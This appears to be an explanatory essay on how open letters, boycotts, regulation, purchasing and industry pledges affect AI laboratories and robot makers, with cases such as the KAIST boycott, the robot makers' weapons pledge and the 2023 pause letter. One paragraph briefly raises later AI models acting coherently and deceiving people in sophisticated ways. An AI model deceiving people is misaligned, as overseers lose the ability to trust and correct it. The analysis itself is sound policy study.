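# Public pressure, regulation, purchasing, export controls and industry norms as means of changing how technology companies develop risky AI and robots

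## How can anyone tell whether pressure changed what a company does?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and robots mostly decide for themselves what to build, how to test it and when to sell it. Outsiders and employees often want them to decide differently, for example because a model could help an attacker or a robot could carry a gun, and they have various ways to influence these decisions.

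Researchers and members of the public sign open letters to laboratories and governments, such as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. Employees protest to their managers through petitions, walkouts or resignations. Journalists, academics and campaigners publish tests and criticism of products, which reach the makers and their customers. Advisers, ethics boards and outside evaluators talk privately with a company's leaders. Legislators and regulators set rules that bind every company in their territory. Government buyers set conditions that affect only companies seeking their contracts. Export-control authorities limit which foreign countries or persons may receive chips, machines or software, which constrains both domestic sellers and foreign buyers. Companies also press one another through industry norms, meaning pledges, technical standards and other practices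 that no law requires.

Political economists use the term private politics for activists pressing a company directly to behave differently, without new laws or the enforcement of old ones. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) describes this as a strategic contest. In 2000 Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, a family of climate-warming gases, in its drinks dispensers. Instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, it launched a boycott just before the Sydney Olympics, which Coca-Cola was sponsoring, and the company announced that it would eliminate the gases by the 2004 Athens Games. Public politics, which works through legislatures, agencies and courts, is slower, and companies can lobby there too. The two routes can mix, and *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) lists the risk of drawing in politicians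 among the harms a campaign can do.

Did Greenpeace win? That depends on how much Coca-Cola actually changed, and on what it would have done anyway.

### How far the change went

Imagine a maker of four-legged robots under attack for selling to armies. It can respond at four levels:

1. A public statement: the chief executive says that robots should not carry weapons.
2. A written policy: the terms of sale forbid buyers to mount them.
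3. A product or release decision: the company cancels its armed version.
4. A research or training programme: it closes the project in which engineers were teaching the robot to pick targets.

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, would reach the fourth level by abandoning or redesigning a training run. Coca-Cola's announcement was a statement that included a date, and it became a product decision only once the dispensers changed.

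Researchers who study corporate campaigns make similar distinctions. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, separates concrete concessions from symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. King (2021), arguing the other side at the same seminar, complains that pressure too often ends in gestures. King also contrasts "coupled" adoption of a reform with "decoupled" adoption, in which the reform stays separate from the firm's daily work.

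Low-level changes can lead to deeper ones. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes research by McDonnell, King and Soule on 300 large American corporations. The companies that activists targeted most were the most likely to set up a social-responsibility committee or publish a social-responsibility report. These moves were often defensive, but a report of 200 or 300 pages needs expert staff, sometimes former activists, who then argue for the cause inside the company. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories for years, then wrote a code of conduct in 1999 and began auditing the factories against it. So a statement or policy is some evidence of a deeper change, though weak evidence.

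Durability is how long a change lasts, and whether it survives shifts in the market or in politics. A change can last even when the campaign for it got facts wrong. In 1995 Shell decided not to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage platform, in the North Sea. Baron recounts that Shell kept to this decision even after an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal harm, and after Greenpeace apologised for overestimating the oil left on board.

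Displacement happens when one company or country gives up work and another takes it over. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) concluded that campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia improved wages significantly but probably encouraged some plants to leave the country. Displacement can cancel the whole gain for anyone worried about a dangerous technology itself rather than one company's part in it.

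### Whether the pressure caused it

Pressure changed what a company does only if the company would have acted differently without it, and nobody can directly observe what it would have done. The company's conduct alone doesn't reveal the cause either. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) points out that a firm may do the same good deed for profit, out of altruism or under threat. Four checks can help in judging whether pressure made the difference.

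Timing is the easiest test to apply. In June 1995, a boycott cut sales at Shell's German petrol stations by 20 to 30 percent. On June 19, the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join, and by the end of the month Shell UK had dropped the plan that had prompted the boycott. It is hard to explain that decision without the boycott. But timing can mislead, because companies may act in anticipation of a campaign. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network got Home Depot to promise to phase out timber from old-growth forests, then turned to Home Depot's competitor Lowe's. Lowe's agreed before the group had run any advertisements, so a search for concessions that followed protests would have missed this one.

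The reason the company gave is useful evidence but not fully reliable, because a firm that admits it gave in to pressure shows activists that it is an easy target. In Baron and Diermeier's model, easier targets attract more aggressive campaigns. The copy-shop chain Kinko's, which the same group pressed, concluded that the demands were consistent with its own environmental policies, which may have been true. Remarks that don't flatter the speaker are stronger evidence. An aide to BP's chief executive told Baron that the company positioned itself as green because it might lose ground to competitors if customers saw it as "relatively bad".

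A company may also change for reasons other than the pressure. Real wages for unskilled workers rose by 50 percent in the 1990s at the Indonesian plants that activists targeted. But Harrison and Scorse (2006) stress in *Improving the conditions of workers?* that the Indonesian government was greatly increasing the minimum wage in the same years, prompted by the US government. The 50 percent rise combines both effects, so an account that mentioned only the activists would overstate their influence.

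The strongest check is to compare pressured companies with similar ones that nobody pressured, but it is also the hardest to carry out. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in targeted regions or sectors before and after anti-sweatshop campaigns began. It found large real wage increases, along with lower profits and investment.

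The best model of the method comes from outside business ethics. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) asked whether the sit-ins of early 1960, in which black students occupied segregated lunch counters, caused Southern stores to desegregate them. They assembled data on 334 cities, 66 of which had sit-ins between February and mid-April. Because students may have protested where segregation was already weak, Biggs and Andrews controlled for the strength of local civil rights organisations, the segregationist vote, black incomes and many other factors. With these controls, a sit-in still multiplied the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five. Because odds are not probabilities, that would raise a 10 percent chance to roughly 36 percent, not 50. When they compared cities only with others in the same state, the multiple was 4.3.

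They also found that sit-ins and desegregation in one city made desegregation more likely in nearby cities, even where nobody had protested. Similarly, if a rival company watches a campaign and quietly changes its own practice, a researcher who treats that rival as if it had faced no pressure will understate the campaign's effect. The few companies that train frontier models watch each other closely, and there will never be enough of them for a comparison like the one across 334 cities. For most cases in AI, the evidence therefore has to come from the other three checks.

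### When it pays to give way

Baron and Diermeier give a formal version of the choice a company faces. An activist makes a demand, offers a reward *r* for meeting it and threatens a harm *h* for refusing. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit if it carries on as before and π(x_D) for its profit if it does as the activist asks. The company concedes only if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Leave out the reward, allow for the chance that the harm never arrives, and the condition becomes a rule of thumb: a company gives way when

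C < p × L,

where C is the cost of changing, L the loss it would suffer if the threat came true, and p the probability that it does.

Suppose a company earns 12 million dollars from a surveillance feature that campaigners want it to drop, so C is 12 million. If the campaign gained wide support, the company would lose customers worth 60 million, but its managers put the chance of that at 10 percent. The expected cost of refusing is therefore 6 million, so they refuse. Then a newspaper covers the story and the chance rises to 25 percent. The expected cost of refusing is now 15 million, so dropping the feature is cheaper.

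Suppose the company has a third option, which is to spend half a million on a sympathetic statement and a new ethics page that calm things enough to bring the chance down to 15 percent. It then faces 9 million in expected losses plus the half million, and it keeps the feature. The levels of change matter because C usually rises with each level, and a cheap concession at the lowest level can reduce p just enough for the company to avoid an expensive change at the highest.

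The means of influence work on different parts of the inequality. The entries below are what one would expect from the rule, not measurements.

| Means of influence | Cost of changing, C | Probability of loss, p | Size of loss, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Little effect | Rises if press or politicians take it up | Little effect alone |
| Employee protest | Little effect | Rises if staff might really leave | Large where staff are hard to replace |
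| Published test or criticism | Often low, if the fault has a simple fix | Rises with coverage | Grows with the value of the brand |
| Private dialogue | Falls if the outsider finds a cheaper way to comply | Little effect | Little effect |
| Regulation | Falls, because rivals must comply too | Depends on enforcement | The fine or the ban |
| Government purchasing | Falls if the buyer pays for the change | High if the buyer inspects | The contract |
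| Export control | The foreign sales given up | Depends on detection | The penalty for breaking the rule |
| Industry norm | Falls while rivals keep to it | Rises if rivals report breaches | Usually small |

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, examined boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 and distinguished market damage, measured by falls in share price, from damage done through the media. Large firms were vulnerable to both. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought press coverage but had no effect on the share price. Private dialogue can lower C. In 1990 the campaign group Environmental Defense offered to study McDonald's waste with the company, and by Baron's account their task force found 40 steps that would reduce the waste by 80 percent.

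Public pressure tends to fade with time, which helps the company. In an article from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King suggested that firms might do better to "wait it out", since the public cannot attend to any one controversy for long.

Employees have a distinctive influence on L. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, leaving an organisation one objects to, and voice, staying and trying to change it. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applies this distinction to AI researchers, who were hard to replace because they were scarce. An employee gives up less by using voice than by leaving, but voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit. When Google staff signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract, managers had to consider how many signatories might leave. Belfield adds that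 non-disclosure agreements can silence people even after they leave, and that researchers' advantage shrinks if universities train new specialists faster than demand for them grows.

### What the rule leaves out

Some managers refuse to bargain because of their convictions. Baron and Diermeier allow for this by assuming that a certain share of targets are "recalcitrant" and refuse on principle, whatever they stand to lose. Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* gives conviction more weight. It tests a similar model, by the political scientist Joseph Luders, on the Northern Irish government's handling of the civil rights movement in 1968. Luders expected a target to waver, mixing token concessions with repression, when giving way and holding out were both very damaging. The home affairs minister, William Craig, was in that position, but he resisted until he lost his post and went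 on resisting afterwards. Conviction can presumably also lead a manager to make a change that no campaign had made worthwhile.

Reputation among recruits is another gap. Baron and Diermeier list impeded hiring among the harms a campaign can inflict, so it could be included in L, but no manager can put a figure on the people who never applied. Small surveys are about the best evidence available. In a British one that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5 percent of technology workers generally.

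Fear of rivals may be the most serious omission for AI. A company that concedes alone puts itself at a disadvantage. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next two targets, and urge them to make similar changes. A firm competing for customers or technical leadership may refuse a demand it could easily meet, simply because it expects its rivals to refuse. It may gladly accept the same demand once a law or shared norm binds them all.

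### The cases people remember

Most writing about corporate campaigns starts from famous victories, which makes success look more common than it is. Baron observes that the boycotts we remember are generally the ones that worked, and supposes that a full record would show most of them failing. Partial counts are consistent with this. King estimates that a quarter or more of prominent boycotts win some concession, and in a study described by Kellogg Insight, companies met the protesters' demands in about 22 percent of 210 boycotts. Even these counts include only boycotts that somebody noticed. Biggs and Andrews found that the *New York Times* had missed 32 of the 66 cities with sit-ins, and that scholars had ignored the cities with no protest at all. A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the campaigners asked for, because modest demands are easy to grant.

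Lists of campaigns can also understate the effect of pressure, because they leave out the many firms that change their practices early to avoid becoming targets. Baron compares private politics to the presidential veto. Presidents veto few bills, but Congress writes its bills with the veto in mind.

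## Did letters and boycotts over weapons change what robot makers and laboratories do?

Since 2015, AI researchers and robot makers have signed letters and pledges about autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Most were appeals to governments or a whole industry. In one, the signers threatened to boycott a single university in South Korea, which responded within a day.

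### Three appeals, 2015 to 2018

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, and the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, released the earliest of the letters in July 2015 at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories argued that these weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials, so once one major power built them, every other power could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. The proposed ban excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human chooses. The signatories made no promise about their own work and named no company.

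Two years later, more than a hundred company founders and executives signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), addressed to the member states of that treaty, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. Elon Musk signed, as did Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI laboratory DeepMind and the heads of several robot makers. They "implored" the member states to find a way to prevent an arms race and offered their engineers' technical advice. The letter was more cautious than its press release, which demanded a ban (Fortune, 2017). The signatories also complained that the first meeting of the convention's new expert group, due the following day, had been cancelled because a few states hadn't paid their contributions.

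Only the 2018 pledge committed the people who signed it. Fortune (2018) reported that, because international rules were lacking, they promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone who did. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals among the signatories. Google DeepMind signed a month after its parent company, under pressure from staff, had published its own weapons policy.

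For a company, signing amounts to a written policy, which is a step above a public statement. It is doubtful that signing changed any company's behaviour, because most of those who signed already agreed. Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian robot maker Clearpath signed in 2017, and his company signed in 2018 and again in 2022. Conn describes him as a long-standing opponent of these weapons. Universities and AI societies also signed, but they had no weapons business to give up.

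Musk is a better test, since he signed all three documents and owns companies that could build such weapons. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (February 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI had entered a secretive contest to make software for steering swarms of drones by voice. According to The Decoder, the contest's later phases include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, treats this as a reversal of the positions Musk signed in 2017 and 2018.

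It is certainly a change of direction, but it is harder to say whether it breaks the pledge. The pledge's organisers defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one where no person makes the final decision to kill. The swarm falls outside that definition if a soldier approves each strike aloud, but inside it if the soldier names a hillside and the drones choose whom to kill there. The signatories appointed nobody to rule on such questions, so a signatory who comes close to breaking the pledge faces little more than bad press.

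### Eleven years of talks

The letters were aimed mainly at governments, so they should be judged by what governments did. The UN talks were already under way when Walsh's first letter appeared, so the letters did not cause them. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate to 2013, with expert meetings from 2014.

Support for new rules clearly grew afterwards, although the counts of supporters measure slightly different things. Conn counted 26 countries in favour of some type of ban in April 2018. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 that wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's voting members, a majority. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations.

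Support has not been enough, because the convention decides by consensus and any member can block an agreement. In 2023 the members gave the expert group three more years to discuss the issue, but no permission to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called this the "lowest common denominator". The group finished its report on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened it at the end, partly by removing references to the design and development of weapons. This may be the most important deletion for AI and robotics companies, because rules that leave out design and development would apply mainly to the armies that use the weapons and much less to the engineers who build them.

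The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts may recommend whether it should be binding, and News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted a binding treaty was still possible. The agreement goes further than the 2023 mandate allowed. It came eleven years after researchers asked for a ban to prevent an arms race, and activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in combat in a few places.

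The letters probably account for only a small part of the growth in support for rules. They gave diplomats and campaigners the names of famous scientists to cite, but the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope all pressed for rules over the same years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) links the growing alarm to the use of these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Wars that people can watch on their phones probably influence foreign ministries more than scientists' signatures do. The large arms-producing states, whose agreement mattered most, changed their positions little.

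### The KAIST boycott, day by day

On 20 February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-run university, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that they were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official listed four tasks, to be finished by the end of the year:

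- a command system that used AI,
- navigation for an unmanned submarine,
- a training system for aviation,
- a technique for tracking objects.

Jun also defined AI arms in general, writing that they "would search for and eliminate targets without human control" and might include armed quadcopters. Neither phrase described the centre's four tasks, but accounts abroad linked both to the centre. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that Korean media had suggested the centre was working on armed quadcopters, and the boycott's organisers later used the words about eliminating targets to describe the laboratory itself.

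The alarm still had some basis. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, traces the talk of a race for autonomous arms to the partners' own press release. Park also notes that Hanwha Systems' chief executive had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". Methods for tracking objects have both civilian and military uses, such as following a lost hiker or guiding a missile.

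On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) then wrote privately to South Korea's foreign minister, copying KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, to ask what the centre was for and whether it intended to build fully autonomous weapons. At about the same time, Walsh privately asked the university for assurances about the centre's goals but received none.

On Wednesday 4 April, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, announced a boycott of KAIST. In their letter, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), they pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The timing may have been deliberate,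 since the UN expert group was due to meet in Geneva the following Monday.

KAIST replied within hours. In a statement dated 5 April, Shin said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or "killer robots". The Taipei Times (2018) quotes his promise that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", which is almost the same wording as in the boycott letter. KAIST also emailed the signatories, and HeraldK's *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott* reports that some wrote back to thank it.

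Walsh called the quick response a success but did not lift the boycott at once. He said the statement left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018), and he wanted to consult the others first. They ended the boycott on Monday 9 April, the day the UN meeting opened. In TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, Walsh said, "We initially sought assurances in private", and pointed out that public assurances had come a day after the announcement.

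### Did KAIST change its plans?

The boycott may have stopped KAIST, a university, from building killer robots, or KAIST may never have planned to build any and the boycott only got it to say so.

The list of projects supports the second reading. In February the Hanwha official named a command system, submarine navigation, aviation training and object tracking. In April, during the boycott, KAIST's description of the centre's work still included all four: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. According to Park, the university said on the same Thursday as Shin's statement that it would continue both its work with Hanwha and its defence research.

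A sceptic can point out, however, that KAIST removed the notice of the centre's opening from its website and began calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". Walsh had also heard that all four projects were autonomous weapons projects. Some of the work might have drifted towards weapons if nobody had complained, and Shin's promise may have prevented that. But embarrassment over a headline would also explain KAIST's behaviour, and no one has shown that the university changed any task.

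Later events also fit the idea of a clarification. KAIST won a seven-year government project to run a Future Defense AI Research Center, starting in 2019, and two of its professors obtained a defence laboratory for clusters of unmanned systems. In 2020, Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI. The agreement covered joint projects, internships and recruitment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2023, another Hanwha company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a centre on the campus to develop self-driving vehicles for military use, as KED Global's *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs* reports. The partnership that had alarmed the researchers therefore grew, but none of these announcements describes a weapon that picks its own targets, so KAIST may well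 have kept its word.

On the four-level scale, the boycott produced a public statement containing a commitment close to a written policy, but no visible change to a research programme. The evidence that the boycott caused the statement is unusually good for a single case, because the university received the same question privately and publicly within a few weeks and gave a public answer only to the public version.

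### Why the threat got an answer

The researchers asked only for a statement from KAIST's president that the university would not develop autonomous weapons. If it really had no plans to do so, it could agree without changing its work. They didn't ask KAIST to close the centre, leave Hanwha or give up military work, and Walsh himself thought that robots should clear minefields.

The university had more to lose by refusing. KAIST ranked 95th in the world that year and second in South Korea, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea". A research university depends on visits, joint papers and the regard of other scientists, and some of the best-known people in the field were proposing to withdraw all three. The threat was also easy to believe, because the signatories needed nobody's permission to carry it out. Unlike a consumer boycott, which depends on millions of people changing what they buy,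 it required only that 56 professors decline invitations.

The boycott was helped by the fact that everyone knew who had to act and what would end it. The 2015 letter had some 600 times as many signatures, but it asked for a ban that governments had to make and no single reader could grant. The head of a robotics company could have agreed with every word and carried on as before, and a government lost nothing by ignoring it.

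Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. The threatened boycott may have been unfair, since most people at KAIST had nothing to do with the centre, but it worked because it covered the whole university. A boycott of the centre alone would have affected 25 researchers, who could have ignored it because their main partner was an arms company.

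For the same reason, a boycott would probably not work on Hanwha. An arms company has fewer academic collaborators to lose, and complying would mean giving up its business. Norway excluded Hanwha from its national investment fund on ethical grounds in 2008, and the group was still making weapons ten years later. We also cannot tell from the KAIST case whether the researchers could have won more by asking for more, because they asked for something small and got it.

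### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers pledged in an open letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, which are mobile machines sold for many uses, such as Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. No boycott had demanded the pledge. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes the letter's full text.

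The pressure came from videos that people had posted online in the preceding months, showing guns strapped to robots they had bought. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, notes that some of these robots came from the signatories themselves. The companies said they made the pledge because armed robots would damage public trust in the whole technology. This motive is as much commercial as moral, which makes the pledge more believable, at least while the companies hope to sell mainly to factories and homes.

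The six companies promise that they "will not weaponize" their advanced-mobility general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and "will not support others to do so". Their commitments about customers are much weaker: they will review a buyer's intended use "when possible" and "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. The letter provides for no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for dealing with a customer who lies. A company could refuse a sale, or cut off software updates after learning of an abuse, but the pledge requires neither.

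The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so the pledge doesn't rule out military work. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter in *Robotics industry takes a stand*, but pointed out that signatories could still sell robots to armies and police forces for surveillance, or build other kinds of armed robots. It also noted that Boston Dynamics belongs to Hyundai, and that another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a legged "defense robot" with weapon systems. Rotem had said that a different military robot it made was based on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Boston Dynamics could therefore keep its pledge while a sister company used what Boston Dynamics had learned.

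A maker breaches the pledge if it mounts a weapon on a robot, designs the fittings for one, or sells to a buyer it knows will add one. If a customer says it wants a robot for inspecting pipes and then bolts on a rifle, the customer has misused the machine and the maker has at most failed to check. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed robot dogs carrying automatic rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodia, and observers identified the machines as Unitree's. The footage alone doesn't show whether Unitree broke the pledge, because an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and arm it itself. If Unitree knew about the sale and its purpose, it broke the pledge. If it didn't, the episode shows how little a review of customers "when possible" can catch. For people worried about the weapon itself, the presence of armed robots in the exercise matters more than whether Unitree knew.

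Other companies never signed the pledge. Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia showed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle at an American army trade show in 2021, and its chief executive said the company would not dictate how its government customers used its machines. More recently Foundation, a start-up in San Francisco, has marketed a humanoid robot to the military. Such companies limit what a voluntary pledge by six firms can achieve, because an army that Boston Dynamics turns away can buy from them instead.

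The signatories of the pledge wrote that their commitment alone was not enough, and called on policymakers to prohibit misuse. In Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics has its headquarters, legislators introduced a bill in 2023 to ban making, selling or operating robots with weapons mounted on them, and the company supported it. The bill would have covered buyers who mount weapons on robots themselves, whom the pledge does not bind, but it did not pass in the 2023–24 session. It also exempted the military and its contractors, so even if it had passed, Ghost Robotics could have gone on selling to the army.

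## Have open letters slowed the development of the most capable AI models?

The pledges on autonomous weapons required little of most signatories, because few of them made weapons. Complying with letters about frontier AI would require more of the companies concerned, because their main business is training ever more capable models. The Future of Life Institute published one letter in March 2023 and another in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published one in May 2023, and employees of the companies published another in July 2026.

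### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit.

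Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly answered this by suggesting a limit on the computing power used in a training run, which is a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many academics signed the letter, but most heads of the leading laboratories did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

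No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Musk founded his own laboratory, xAI, the same year. His critics can reasonably doubt that he wanted a pause for its own sake, but his conduct is little evidence of why thousands of others signed.

The companies' refusal isn't surprising. Stopping would have set each of them back six months in a race, and the signatories threatened no consequences for carrying on. The researchers who boycotted KAIST could withhold their own visits and collaboration, but most signatories of the pause letter had nothing that OpenAI or Google needed. The institute believed that the laboratories might privately welcome a pause if all of them took it. That may have been right, but no company could be sure from a letter that its rivals would stop too.

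Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later gave a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had "made little sense back then" because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since his company would have had to stop, but the argument is serious. It doesn't address the letter's other purpose, giving governments time to write rules.

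### What the signatories expected

Almost none of the early signatories who explained themselves had signed with much hope of a six-month pause either. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to them that spring for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, and reported the results in *Why They're Worried*. One signatory, the Rice University computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

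They signed for other reasons. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed the companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, was addressing regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

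The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. The interviews took place after the letter came out, when it was already fairly clear that no laboratory was stopping, so people who had hoped for a pause in March may have remembered by May that they had hoped for less.

The letter drew public and government attention. Axios credited it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and reported that the White House had gathered technology executives to make safety commitments and that the British government was preparing a summit on frontier AI. By then Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was calling the British process the best hope of slowing AI down, a more modest claim than he had made at first. According to the institute, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter within days to press its members on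 AI ethics.

It is much harder to say how much of this the letter caused. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT a few months earlier and would have had questions about it anyway. The letter probably influenced which worries people discussed, and perhaps how soon politicians took them up. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

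### One sentence about extinction

The next letter was easier to sign because it made almost no demands. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, presented a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. It was addressed to no one in particular and proposed no policy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that people might object to small details in a longer statement.

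Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Altman signed this time, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Musk and Wozniak did not, nor did anyone from Meta. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the letter's lack of detail appealed to the executives because they could make their technology sound powerful without limiting what they might do later.

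The statement gave the companies nothing to comply with, so it can't be said to have failed. It got the heads of the laboratories to make a public statement, which is the lowest of the four levels of change, and gave campaigners an admission to quote back at them.

Critics of all these letters commonly share Meyer's suspicion and also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports a more recent version of the objection, that fear of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

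The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that the two kinds of harm "are not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported work on misleading claims about AI and the European Union's AI law. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were more worried about misinformation, job losses and concentrated power than about extinction, which supports the institute's reply. Axios also found that public conversation that autumn focused on social, political and economic risks, which suggests the letters had not crowded those subjects out.

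The criticism that open letters are advertising fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. An executive who signs a statement about how enormously powerful his product is loses nothing and may impress investors. It is hard to see how a company would profit from a demand to stop training its next model, and the leading companies did not act as if they expected to. The concern that large companies will write the rules is separate and depends on the details of each law.

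### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a bigger demand and a much broader list of signatories. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 initial signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. A retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates signed too. The public could add their names, and by August 2026 more than 134,000 had. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers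 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also reports that 64 percent of Americans in a poll the institute commissioned opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

Only governments can impose a prohibition, but the statement did not name any government. The signatories did not quite agree on what they had asked for. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, while Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

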